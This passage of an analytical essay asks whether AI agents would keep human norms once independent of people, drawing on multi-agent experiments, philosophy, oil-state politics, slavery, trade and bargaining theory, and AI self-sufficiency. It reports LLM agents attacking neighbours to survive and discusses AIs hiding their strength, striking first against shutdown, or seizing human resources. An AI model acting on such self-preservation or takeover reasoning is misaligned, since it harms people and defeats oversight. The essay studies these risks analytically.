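The game made compliance easy, however. An agent gained 4 points for eating the harmless forbidden berry and lost 35 if it was hit, so the berry stopped being worth eating once the chance of punishment passed 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The actual incentive to eat it was even smaller, because there were plenty of permitted berries nearby. In the model of repeated choice, this experiment covers only small values of *g*, the gain from breaking a norm, but the argument from dependence is weakest when *g* is large.

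### Where the motive to punish comes from

The experimenters set the 15-point reward for hitting an offender and decided which berries were taboo. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that they did not show how such norms arise. They compare their set-up to medieval Iceland, where an official declared the law and private citizens enforced it. Icelanders could take an outlaw's property, whereas someone who cuts off a profitable AI usually loses money.

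Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents work out for themselves what to punish in two games. In one, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered, so the group did best if everyone planted the same one. But half of the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half got twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grew only if the agents concentrated on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution.

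In both games, an agent's colour changed to match its latest work and could turn grey after it ate, so the others could usually spot a free rider. The first zap from another agent froze its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducted 10 points from the target and removed it from the game for another 25 steps.

Each agent also had a *classifier*, which learned from a public record of every zap to predict what the group would punish. An agent earned a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicted punishment and lost twice as much for zapping when it didn't. The comparison agents learned in the same way but had no such bonus.

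The agents with the bonus coordinated better and earned more in total over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. They zapped each other about as often as the comparison agents did in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the benefit must have come from a change in what they punished. When each agent could learn only from the zaps it saw itself, the group still did better than the comparison agents, but by less. A public record of how AI systems misbehave and what their owners did about it might help people in the same way.

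The bonus is a narrow innate social drive that makes agents like punishing whatever others punish. It doesn't reward obeying a norm, and neither did anything else in the experiment. The agents complied because they learned that breaking the norm got them zapped, so the experiment shows instrumental compliance among agents designed to be willing enforcers. Students who paid to punish free riders showed that people already have some of this willingness.

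In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a public goods game in which they could choose to spend their own resources to reward contributors or penalise free riders. Some models kept cooperation high throughout. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, cooperated much less than some ordinary ones. One possible explanation is that the ordinary models followed cooperative habits from human text while the reasoning models calculated what each choice would bring them. The models also differed in other ways, so this is only a hint that norms learned from text could weaken as agents deliberate more.

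### What happens when punishment stops

Köster and colleagues came closest to testing whether compliance outlasts punishment. At various stages of training, they took single agents out of the society and put each in a room with one berry for up to 30 steps, with no other agents there to punish it. Agents from the worlds with taboos still avoided the forbidden berries, including the harmless forbidden berry in the world with two taboos.

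The researchers had switched off learning for the test. With learning switched on, an agent that tried the berry could have stopped avoiding it, so this behaviour may not be an internalised norm, even though it looks exactly like one.

The useful taboo might not have lasted any longer than the pointless one. A pink berry also brings 4 points immediately, and agents without a taboo never connected it with the harm that came 100 steps later. So agents that kept learning after the punishment stopped might well have gone back to eating the poisonous berries. A norm that benefits the agent following it can still disappear if the agent doesn't know why it is beneficial.

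Vinitsky and colleagues found that a norm could weaken even while agents could still punish each other. In their main experiments, they stopped each agent's classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell back. They couldn't establish why. One of their suggestions is that once almost no agent broke the norm, the classifiers received no more examples of punishment for breaking it. They then stopped classifying violations as offences, and the old behaviour returned. If this is right, it is a problem for the agents that Silver and Sutton want, which would never stop learning.

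Some conventions don't need anyone to enforce them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy was instructed to maximise its own points, wasn't told that it belonged to a group, and could see only its last five interactions.

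With three of the four models, the whole group agreed on a letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The process closely followed an established mathematical model of how conventions form. Once a group agreed, it generally kept its letter indefinitely, because any copy that chose differently lost points.

The convention of driving on the left lasts for the same reason. An AI that shared the roads with people would follow it without any police, as long as it wanted to avoid collisions. Norms of honesty and respect for property are different, because an agent can often gain by breaking them while others follow them. The experiment therefore doesn't tell us much about the norms that matter most here. It also never removed the penalty for a mismatch, so it can't show whether the copies would have kept their letter without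 that penalty.

### Norms that nobody would have chosen

The agents in the berry game sometimes settled on blue, which was nobody's favourite. If they happened to plant a lot of blue early while punishing free riders, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. The bonus for punishing as others did then kept the norm in place.

A simplified version of the game, with numbers that are not from the study, shows why such a norm can last. Suppose that each colour's harvest is proportional to the square of its share of the field, since a larger share means both more patches and faster growth. Suppose also that every agent eats whatever is ripe, and that its favourite colour is worth 2 and the others 1. Before the costs of planting and fighting, the rewards are:

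| What the group plants | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
|---|---|---|
| A third of each colour | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All red | 2 | 1 |
| All green | 1 | 2 |
| All blue | 1 | 1 |

Planting only blue is more than twice as good as planting a mixture, so a group that has agreed on blue has something to lose. If agents then replant a share x of the field with red, those that prefer red get

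(1 − x)² + 2x²,

which is less than 1 until x is more than two-thirds. Even the agents that would gain from a red field lose for most of the changeover, and the others are zapping them all the while.

Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. Leibo and colleagues note that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. Both points agree with Chudek and Henrich's view that enforcement can sustain almost any practice, though the simulated agents had no inherited culture and no rival groups to compete with.

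The language models showed another way in which a group can reach an outcome its members didn't choose. In one test, copies of Llama 3.1 could pick only Q or M. With no memory of earlier games, they picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By their third interaction they picked it 56 per cent of the time, because they responded differently to mixed results depending on which letter was involved. Repeated interactions amplified this small difference, and groups came to favour M. Testing one copy at a time would have shown no preference for either letter, so checking AI systems individually may miss biases that emerge when thousands of them work together.

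None of the studies described here tests whether a group of AI agents could settle on a norm that suits the agents but harms people. A disagreement about letters harms nobody, and an all-blue field harms only the agents that planted it. Agents that mostly sanction one another seem more likely to settle on such a norm than agents that mostly depend on human approval, because a group's norms tend to follow the reactions of whoever sanctions its members.

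### An agent that the others cannot punish

In the simulations by Köster and colleagues and by Vinitsky and colleagues, every agent had the same beam and suffered equally from being hit, so no agent was designed to be stronger than the others. None of the studies described here tests whether norms hold when one agent is stronger.

The payoffs in Köster and colleagues' game suggest that an invulnerable agent would learn to punish others for eating the harmless forbidden berry while eating it itself, because that would earn the most points. The berry would be worth 4 points to it whatever the others did, so it would have no reason to obey the taboo, and it would still gain 15 points each time it hit another offender.

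Ashery and colleagues did test agents that took no notice of penalties. Once a group had agreed on a letter, they added some copies that always chose a different one, however many points it cost them. If there were enough of these stubborn copies, the whole group switched to their letter. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about a quarter of the group. Among the language models it varied enormously:

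- With Llama 3, as little as 2 per cent of a group of 48 was enough, which is a single agent. In this case the group had agreed on the letter that the model tended to drift away from.
- With Llama 2, it took as much as 67 per cent, which is no longer a minority.
- Groups of Llama 3.1 that had agreed on the less favoured letter switched without any stubborn copies at all.

The stubborn copies were no stronger than the others and couldn't punish anyone. But like an agent with a very good outside option, they acted the same way however the others reacted. The ordinary copies still wanted points and needed agreement to get them, so they did all the adapting. According to the argument from dependence, a lone AI would adapt to the society around it. But an AI that no longer needed people could change human norms much as the stubborn copies changed the others' behavior.

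### Agents that must find energy to survive

The agents discussed so far tried to earn points but couldn't die from having too few. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world where agents could die. Each agent lived on a 30-by-30 grid, used energy at every step whether or not it moved, and died if its energy ran out. It could collect energy from the ground, give some to a neighbour, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

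In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough for about 20 steps of standing still, in a world with no more to find. In a second version, the instructions added a sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked when told it was a game |
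|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials the two agents searched for energy together until both died.

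An attacker in this world risked no punishment, since its victim would be dead and no one else was there. In the model of repeated choice, the threat term d·p·(V − F) is therefore zero, and only *m*, the agent's own aversion to breaking a norm, could stop it from attacking. Five of the eight models never attacked, presumably because they had learned some reluctance to kill from human text and later training, though some may not have inferred that an attack would prolong their lives.

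The results are fragile. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, and adding one sentence changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in either version.

Their other main experiment casts doubt on a general survival instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that poison on the way would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, compared with every trial when the path was safe. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed its neighbour for energy in half of the earlier trials. Step 2 of the argument from dependence assumes that an agent will want to keep running. That follows for an agent that maximises its future reward, but apparently not for every agent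 trained on human text.

Masumori and Ikegami are nevertheless hopeful. They propose "ecological alignment", in which AI agents that respect a society's values get its resources and support, so the need to survive pushes them to cooperate. This is nearly the same as the argument from dependence. Their simulations didn't test it, because agents got energy from the ground or from other agents' bodies, and no supplier could refuse to feed an agent that had killed others.

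In a proper test, agents would get their energy from others who could withhold it. Once the agents had learned to follow the norms, the experimenters would give one of them its own generator, let it keep learning, and see how long it continued to follow them. None of the studies described here does this, although it would require little more than a modified berry game.

### What the theory implies about independence

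Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests two different results for such a test. One follows from their account of what keeps societies stable. They argue that people disagree permanently but live together peacefully because societies have ways of resolving conflict, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the view that peace comes from people wanting the same things deep down. If they are right, an AI wouldn't need to share human goals to live among people, but it would need to be part of the system of approval and disapproval that supports those shared standards. An agent that was indifferent to approval and that nobody could punish would be outside that system.

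Leibo and colleagues' account of how individuals decide what to do is more favourable. They model people as continuing familiar patterns, roughly as a language model does. Someone who walks into a library lowers her voice because that is what people do there, without working out the chance that a librarian will complain. An agent that decided this way wouldn't notice when it stopped needing the community, and could go on behaving as before.

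The second answer applies only to AI systems that learn mainly from people. Leibo and colleagues think the old fear of agents with alien goals made sense when researchers expected to build powerful AI by reinforcement learning. They point out that a language model has already learned that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone probably isn't, so nobody has to write that into a reward function. Silver and Sutton's plan would produce agents closer to the older kind.

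Even an agent that continues human patterns depends on the behaviour it keeps observing. Leibo and colleagues define a convention as behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent, and precedents accumulate. If machines came to do most of the work with few people around, a new agent would mostly see other machines' behaviour and would learn to continue their patterns instead.

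## Rulers who do not need their subjects

Nobody has yet tested whether a simulated agent would keep respecting its neighbours if it had its own generator. History has rougher tests, in which rulers gained money or weapons that made their subjects much less useful to them. Philosophers were debating what the strong owe the weak long before computers existed.

### Promises to the weak

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining others in the same danger. So nobody can safely ignore everyone else.

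Later in the book, in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, Hobbes answers a character he calls the Fool. The Fool asks why anyone should keep an agreement when he would gain more by breaking it. The Fool thinks the case for breaking it is strongest when the gain would put him beyond the blame and power of other people, as seizing a kingdom might.

Hobbes replies that people should judge a choice by what they could foresee, so a traitor who gets rich through luck still chose badly. He says nobody can defend himself without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him can stay among them only until they notice, and he can't count on them failing to notice. Rebellion will probably fail, and if it succeeds, others will learn from it to rebel against the new king.

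Hobbes's argument is a good one for human beings as long as they depend on one another for protection, but an AI might not depend on humans in this way. It could ally with copies of itself, which might well share its plans. If it could also power and defend itself, one successful breach would let it profit from breaking its agreements, as the Fool hopes to, and the loss of human allies would no longer deter it.

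Hume considers almost exactly this situation in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist mistreatment or make anyone regret it. He thinks people ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only as long as people let them. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to society, and the stronger side here would have no use for such rules.

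Hume reaches a similar conclusion about creatures that are merely self-sufficient. If each human being could survive and reproduce alone, he says, nobody would have a reason to restrain themselves for anyone else's sake. He thinks justice starts in families and spreads to larger societies, and then to foreigners, as people find that they gain from dealing with one another. He doesn't say what would happen if the gains later disappeared, but his account gives no reason to expect justice to last.

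Hume's real examples are less clear-cut than his imaginary one. Europeans, he says, were so much stronger than Native Americans that they were tempted to think themselves in the position of his imaginary masters, and they abandoned humanity as well as justice. So the compassion that was supposed to protect the weak failed when they most needed it. Women do better in his account. Men could always overpower them by acting together, but women commonly break up that alliance by winning over individual men, and so come to share in the rights of society. This overstates women's rights in the eighteenth century, when English law gave a husband control of most of what his wife owned, but the example still matters because it suggests that the weak may have allies among the strong.

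The philosopher David Gauthier tried to base a whole morality on self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, he thinks people can gain much by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Those who train themselves to keep agreements with others of the same disposition can trust one another and get the benefits. They settle the terms by bargaining, and each considers how much she gives up relative to what she could have hoped to gain.

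Suppose an AI and a group of people could produce 10 units of something together, while the AI could produce 2 alone and the people could produce nothing. Cooperation would then add 8 units. If both sides make equal relative concessions, they split the 8 equally, so the AI ends up with 6 and the people with 4. If the AI could produce 9 alone, cooperation would add only 1, and the people would get half a unit. If it could produce all 10 alone, there would be nothing to bargain over. Gauthier excludes from the bargain any advantage gained by making others worse off, but an AI could get from 2 to 10 without making anyone worse off, by building better robots.

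The theory makes it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious problem. Philosophers have offered several solutions. Lawrence Becker points out that most disabled people can contribute if others accommodate them, and proposes insurance for those who can't. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who rely on care contribute by being willing to trust, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. Andrew Cohen suggests that someone could refuse an agreement with a neighbour unless it also protected his own dog.

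People might likewise be safe among powerful AIs if some of the AIs were fond of them and insisted on their protection. That safety would last only while those AIs stayed fond of people and had something to bargain with. A self-sufficient AI would also hardly need people's trust.

Gauthier also hoped that people who learn to cooperate would lose the inclination to cheat. This is close to step 6 of the argument from dependence. The philosopher Jean Hampton doubted that purely self-interested cooperators could motivate themselves in this way without some natural inclination to morality. Her objection resembles Byrnes's point about innate social drives, though she was writing about people.

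### Oil and democracy

A government funded by taxes needs people who work and are willing to pay, while one funded by oil needs only wells, a few thousand skilled workers and customers abroad. If rulers respect their subjects because they need them, oil revenue should make them respect their subjects less.

In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations. Rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also pay for more soldiers and police. And oil wealth can make a country richer without the changes in education and work that usually help people organise.

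Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They argued that a bad government might be the cause of a country's dependence on oil, having ruined its other industries, rather than the result. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose, and some of their results suggested that countries became more democratic.

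Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's long record mixes two different periods. Until about the 1970s, foreign companies ran much of the world's oil industry and kept a large part of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry. When Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data, they found that oil had hindered democracy only after this change. The dividing line makes sense because oil doesn't free a ruler from his subjects until he gets the money, although it is easy to find a convenient dividing line in old data.

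Researchers now broadly agree that oil helps authoritarian governments last, but they disagree about how. In 2015 Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found that it mostly protected dictators from being replaced by other dictators, perhaps because it paid for larger armies and so discouraged coups. If they are right, oil protects rulers from their generals more than from the public. Oil money also does not destroy institutions that already work. Norway was a long-established democracy when it found its first big oil field in 1969, and it is still one today.

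Most of these studies measure whether people can remove their rulers, not how well the rulers treat them. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs, although neither state needs much of their work. Foreigners do most of the work in both countries. They make up more than nine-tenths of Qatar's workforce, and until 2020 most of them couldn't change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatar needed their labour far more than its citizens' labour, but gave them fewer rights. An employer could send one worker home and hire another, so the country's need for foreign workers gave each of them very little power.

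### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to rich countries what oil has done to some poor ones. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then replace more and more senior people. Governments would get their revenue from AI instead of from taxes on wages. Companies and governments would then have little reason to pay for schools and hospitals, and people couldn't win concessions by striking. Drago and Laine want societies to reduce the dangers of AI without concentrating control of it, to build AI that makes ordinary people more useful, and to strengthen democratic institutions while people still have influence.

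This argument is about human rulers, who have ordinary social drives, so it isn't a prediction of how an AI would behave. But if even people stop looking after those they no longer need, there is less reason to expect an agent without such drives to keep doing so.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, customers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI plots against anyone. Anyone who keeps people in charge out of principle may lose to a competitor who doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another. For example, a company with no human staff can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it, and a state that taxes such companies has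 a reason to listen.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is much less worried about people losing their central place. He thinks AI would create so much wealth that people could retire comfortably even if they didn't get everything they wanted. Many people also own shares, pensions or land, and voters could tax the AI companies and share out the money, as Norway saves its oil revenue for the public. These hopes are reasonable, but people can rely on a pension only if courts enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what courts and governments will do once they can run without people.

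AI could make a ruler less dependent on his subjects than oil does, because oil revenue can pay soldiers but can't replace them. Iran had enormous oil revenues in 1978, when striking oil workers halted exports. The following February the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. A ruler with AI soldiers and AI oil workers would not have had either problem, provided the AIs obeyed him.

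### Needed and badly treated

Slave societies depended more completely on the people they enslaved than any modern government depends on its taxpayers. In 1789 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about half a million enslaved people and some 30,000 white colonists. Enslaved people grew nearly all of the sugar and coffee that made it the richest colony in the Caribbean. Yet the planters worked them so hard and fed them so badly that deaths outnumbered births, and the planters bought more people from slave ships to replace those who died.

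When enslaved people became harder to replace, owners took more trouble to keep them alive, which improved their chances of surviving but didn't give them rights. As Britain moved towards banning the slave trade, which it did in 1807, some planters in its colonies gave pregnant women lighter work and rewarded mothers. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, and its enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Owners had a strong interest in that growth, but they still whipped people and sold children away from their parents.

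Economists have even argued that people can be treated worse because they are needed. In 1970 Evsey Domar suggested that landowners turn to slavery or serfdom when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, because free workers could then demand high wages or farm for themselves. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky developed a more general theory in 2011. When workers are scarce, what they produce is worth more, which makes it more profitable to force them to work. But scarce workers may also find better offers elsewhere, which makes force more expensive, so scarcity can increase or reduce forced labor depending on which effect is larger.

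Both seem to have happened after the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. In England, Parliament tried to hold wages down by law, but workers moved to whoever paid more, and serfdom gradually disappeared. In much of eastern Europe, lords later tied peasants more tightly to the land. Historians disagree about why, but part of the reason is probably that towns there were weaker, so peasants had fewer places to run to.

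If an AI is to learn social norms because it depends on people, those who supply its power and repairs need to be able to refuse. If they can't, perhaps because the AI has threatened them or because one government controls them all, its dependence may only give it a reason to guard them closely.

In Byrnes's comparison to slavery, the AIs are the slaves, and they would like to be rid of their owners. He says owners can make a great deal of money from people who would kill them if they could, until there is a revolt. The slaves of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791. Before that, the planters could have taken their profits as evidence that the system was working.

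### Allies who were no longer useful

Sutton asked in a talk why people assume that AIs will be terrible and won't cooperate. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes answers with the example of the European conquest of the Americas. Byrnes says that trade with Native Americans would have benefited Europeans, but killing or enslaving them and taking their property benefited Europeans more. Many Native Americans helped the newcomers and made alliances with them, but Europeans later broke the treaties.

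That is a harsh summary, because disease did much of the killing and Europeans didn't always discard their allies. The city-state of Tlaxcala, whose soldiers helped Hernán Cortés capture the Aztec capital in 1521, kept some of its privileges under Spanish rule long after Spain stopped needing its army.

The Great Lakes region is a closer test of whether norms outlast need, because people there developed shared norms first. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White describes how, from the mid-seventeenth century, French traders and officials needed furs from the region's Algonquian peoples, and each side needed the other as an ally. Neither could simply give the other orders. After a killing, for example, the French wanted to execute the killer, while the Algonquians often expected his people to make amends with gifts. Over many years, the two sides improvised ceremonies and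 compromises that both could accept.

Some of these customs survived Britain's defeat of France and lasted in some form, with interruptions, for about 150 years. They collapsed after the War of 1812. Britain stopped supporting its Native allies, American settlers arrived in large numbers, and the United States needed neither the alliance nor much of the trade. Within a few decades, it had pushed most of the region's Native peoples off their land.

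Most of the settlers who ended the arrangement had never learned its customs. Some of the old traders had Algonquian wives and children and may have cared about the customs for their own sake, but the settlers outnumbered them. Something similar could happen with AI systems, since companies replace their models every few months. Even if one model came to value its human partners, a later one trained when people were less useful might never learn to do so.

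### Care without need

Adults also look after many people and animals they don't need. Byrnes points out that working adults could band together to kill their pets, zoo animals and their frail retired parents, and take what they own, but don't because they like having them around. He hopes for AIs that care about people in this way, and so would make the world pleasant for them even if the AIs were better at everything.

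These examples show that power without need doesn't always lead to abuse, but they all involve humans, who have social drives to begin with. Retired parents also have other protection, because they vote, often own property, and have children who expect to be old one day. They spent years looking after those children, whose affection began in dependence and outlasted it, but the children were already able to love.

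Pets and zoo animals are better examples of powerless subjects, and they live on terms that suit their keepers. Even a much-loved dog has no say in whether its owner has it neutered. An AI could be fond of people in the same way, keeping them healthy and entertained while ignoring their laws and their wish to govern themselves. People might prefer that to an indifferent AI that obeyed every rule until it no longer had to, but the fond AI would have come to care about people without adopting their norms.

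### What a person could sell to a better worker

Some economists would object that the strong never entirely stop needing the weak, because two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The reason is *comparative advantage*, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other things than the other side would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 parts or do 50 repairs, while a person can make 1 part or do 1 repair. In the time each needs for one repair, the AI could make 2 parts and the person could make 1. If the AI gives her 1.5 parts for doing a repair, she ends up with half a part more than if she had made parts herself. The AI also gains half a part, because it can make 2 parts in the time it saves. Both gain at any rate between 1 and 2 parts per repair.

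The AI won't pay more than 2 parts for a repair, because above that price it does better to make the repair itself. A person who does one repair an hour can earn at most 2 parts an hour. If food, housing and heating cost her 3 parts for every hour she works, she can't live on what she earns, even though both sides gain from every trade.

| What the AI can do in an hour | Most it would pay for a repair | Could a person live on that if upkeep costs 3? |
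|---|---|---|
| 100 parts or 50 repairs | 2 parts | No |
| 1,000 parts or 500 repairs | 2 parts | No |
| 100 parts or 25 repairs | 4 parts | Yes |
| 100 parts or 100 repairs | 1 part | No, and trade gains neither side anything |

An AI that becomes ten times better at both jobs pays people no more than before, because the amount depends on how much better it is at one job than at the other. People would do well if some kind of work stayed unusually hard for machines, as in the third row, and badly if robots caught up in every kind of work.

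Upkeep might have been well below 1 part an hour before the AI arrived, and then risen because demand from data centres and robot factories pushed up the price of land and electricity. If people kept enough land and electricity for themselves, they could ignore the AI and go on trading with one another much as they do now. They would then be relying more on their property than on their wages.

But the AI may have no reason to buy what it could take. In the first row of the table, the most it can gain from an hour of the person's work is 1 part, which it gets by paying the lowest price she would accept. If the land and power that keep her alive are worth 3 parts an hour to it, taking them is three times as profitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection in 2024, arguing that comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but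 not that it is better than killing the other side and using its resources. Byrnes notes that AIs would also gain a little from being rid of people, since they could relax the rules on air pollution.

Katja Grace, another researcher on AI risk, was more hopeful in 2023. She disputed the common claim that an advanced AI would no more trade with humans than humans trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, she argued, such as cleaning places people can't reach, and the main reason people don't hire them is that people can't talk to them. AIs and people can talk, so trade between them is possible, but as the table shows, trade doesn't guarantee people a living wage.

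### Legal rights for AI

If trade needs secure property, the law might be able to provide it. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Without such rights, they say, people and an AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch the AI off or change its goals at any time, so it has a reason to strike first. People know this, so they have a reason to strike first too. An AI with rights would have something to lose by attacking, because each small trade would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason to keep the peace.

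They think a mere promise not to hurt AIs would achieve much less, because people would get nothing in return and would be tempted to break it. This fits the model of repeated choice, in which an agent behaves better if cooperation is worth more to it. But rights could also help the AI become independent, since it could save its earnings and legally buy generators and robots.

Barnett defends a similar plan with the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. He says that if the AI were about as capable as a human, stealing paperclips would be a poor strategy, since people might catch it and switch it off. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy them. He accepts that an AI that valued theft in itself would still steal, but thinks such goals are rare. Byrnes answers that owning property doesn't remove the temptation to do worse things. For instance, an AI that would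 profit from a pandemic might own a great deal and still release a virus if it thought it could get away with it.

Barnett also appeals to the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that because war is costly, there is usually some deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose that people and an AI are arguing over resources worth 1. If the AI has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each side 0.1, it can expect 0.4 from fighting. It should accept any deal that gives it more, so people could keep up to 0.6. If its chance of winning rises to 0.95 and its costs fall to 0.02, it can expect 0.93 from fighting. Both sides should still prefer a deal to war, but people can now keep at most 0.07.

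Even that peace might fail because, as Fearon argued, a side that is growing stronger can't easily bind itself to honour today's terms later. People who expect their share to shrink from 0.6 to 0.07 have a motive to shut the AI down while they can, and an AI that knows this has a motive to hide how strong it is becoming. Courts could help only if the AI couldn't overpower or replace whoever enforces their decisions.

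Barnett expects the danger to fall again once people have little power, because they would no longer be in the way. He points out that hunter-gatherers almost never interfere with anyone's plans today, so hardly anyone has a reason to attack them. Yet loggers, miners and ranchers have driven many such groups off their land because they wanted the land, not because they felt threatened.

He has another argument, which doesn't depend on what people can offer. Today's AIs may want a rule that protects the less capable, because they will one day be weaker than newer AIs, much as today's workers will one day be old. Such a rule could cover people too, but that would be up to the AIs that made it. They could just as well protect outdated AIs and leave people out, as human beings have made generous rules for the old and the sick but mostly haven't extended them to chickens.

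## What machines would need to maintain themselves without people

People would have to rely on an AI's goodwill only once machines could do without people, which would take a great deal of physical work. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, suggests counting a population of AIs as self-sufficient only if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to run the mines, chip factories and power stations it depended on.

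Today's AI systems would probably fail this test within a week.

### What would run out first

The racks in a modern data centre hold so much computing hardware that they can overheat within minutes if the cooling pumps stop. The pumps and processors both need electricity. Automatic controls balance a grid's supply and demand from second to second, but people decide which power stations to run, clear faults and repair lines after storms. Without people, one fault would lead to another until much of the grid shut down. Most data centres have backup diesel generators, usually with fuel for a day or two.

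| Need | Who meets it now | How soon a data centre would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Technicians, water companies, makers of pumps and chillers | Minutes if the pumps stop, months if nobody services them |
| Electricity from the grid | Control-room staff, line crews, power-station workers | Hours to days |
| Fuel for power stations | Miners, gas workers, railway and pipeline crews | Days for gas, weeks for coal, up to two years for nuclear |
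| Small repairs | Technicians with a store of spare parts | Weeks to months |
| Transformers and other heavy equipment | A few specialised factories | Years |
| New processors | Chip factories and everyone who supplies them | Years |

These times are rough estimates and would vary a lot from place to place. A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might run for months.

Some of these needs are also more useful than others to anyone who wants to punish an AI. Cutting the power works at once, so even an agent that learns slowly could connect the loss with what it had just done. Refusing to sell it new processors might not hurt it for years. But electricity may also be easier for an AI to supply for itself. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries needs no fuel deliveries or control room. Someone has to replace a failed part occasionally, but that is much simpler than making a chip.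 An AI could therefore stop depending on people for power well before it stopped depending on them for processors.

Software already does part of the repair work. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the maintenance tickets from a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. About 46 per cent of the tickets concerned software, 41 per cent hardware and 13 per cent the building and its surroundings. An AI with access to the cluster could handle many of the software problems by itself.

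The researchers also built a system that warns of some hardware faults, typically 17 to 36 hours ahead. It was best at predicting overheating, where it caught 80 per cent of faults and 63 per cent of its warnings were correct. After a warning, human operators inspect the processor, move its work elsewhere or schedule a repair. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model for diagnosing faulty machines at Google cut downtime by 18 per cent for GPUs and 16 per cent for TPUs, Google's own AI processors. Such tools may let a data centre run with fewer technicians, but someone still has to replace the faulty cards.

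### Where the spare card comes from

Miners dig up quartz, refiners turn it into nearly pure silicon, and other firms grow crystals from the silicon and slice them into wafers. A chip factory, or fab, then spends about three months building circuits on each wafer, layer by layer, with gases and light-sensitive chemicals from specialist suppliers. Printing the finest patterns requires a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML says each machine has more than 100,000 parts.

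A failure in one part of a supply chain can hold up the rest. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene closed the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which produce much of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. The mines would have stayed shut without people, but crews had them working again within weeks.

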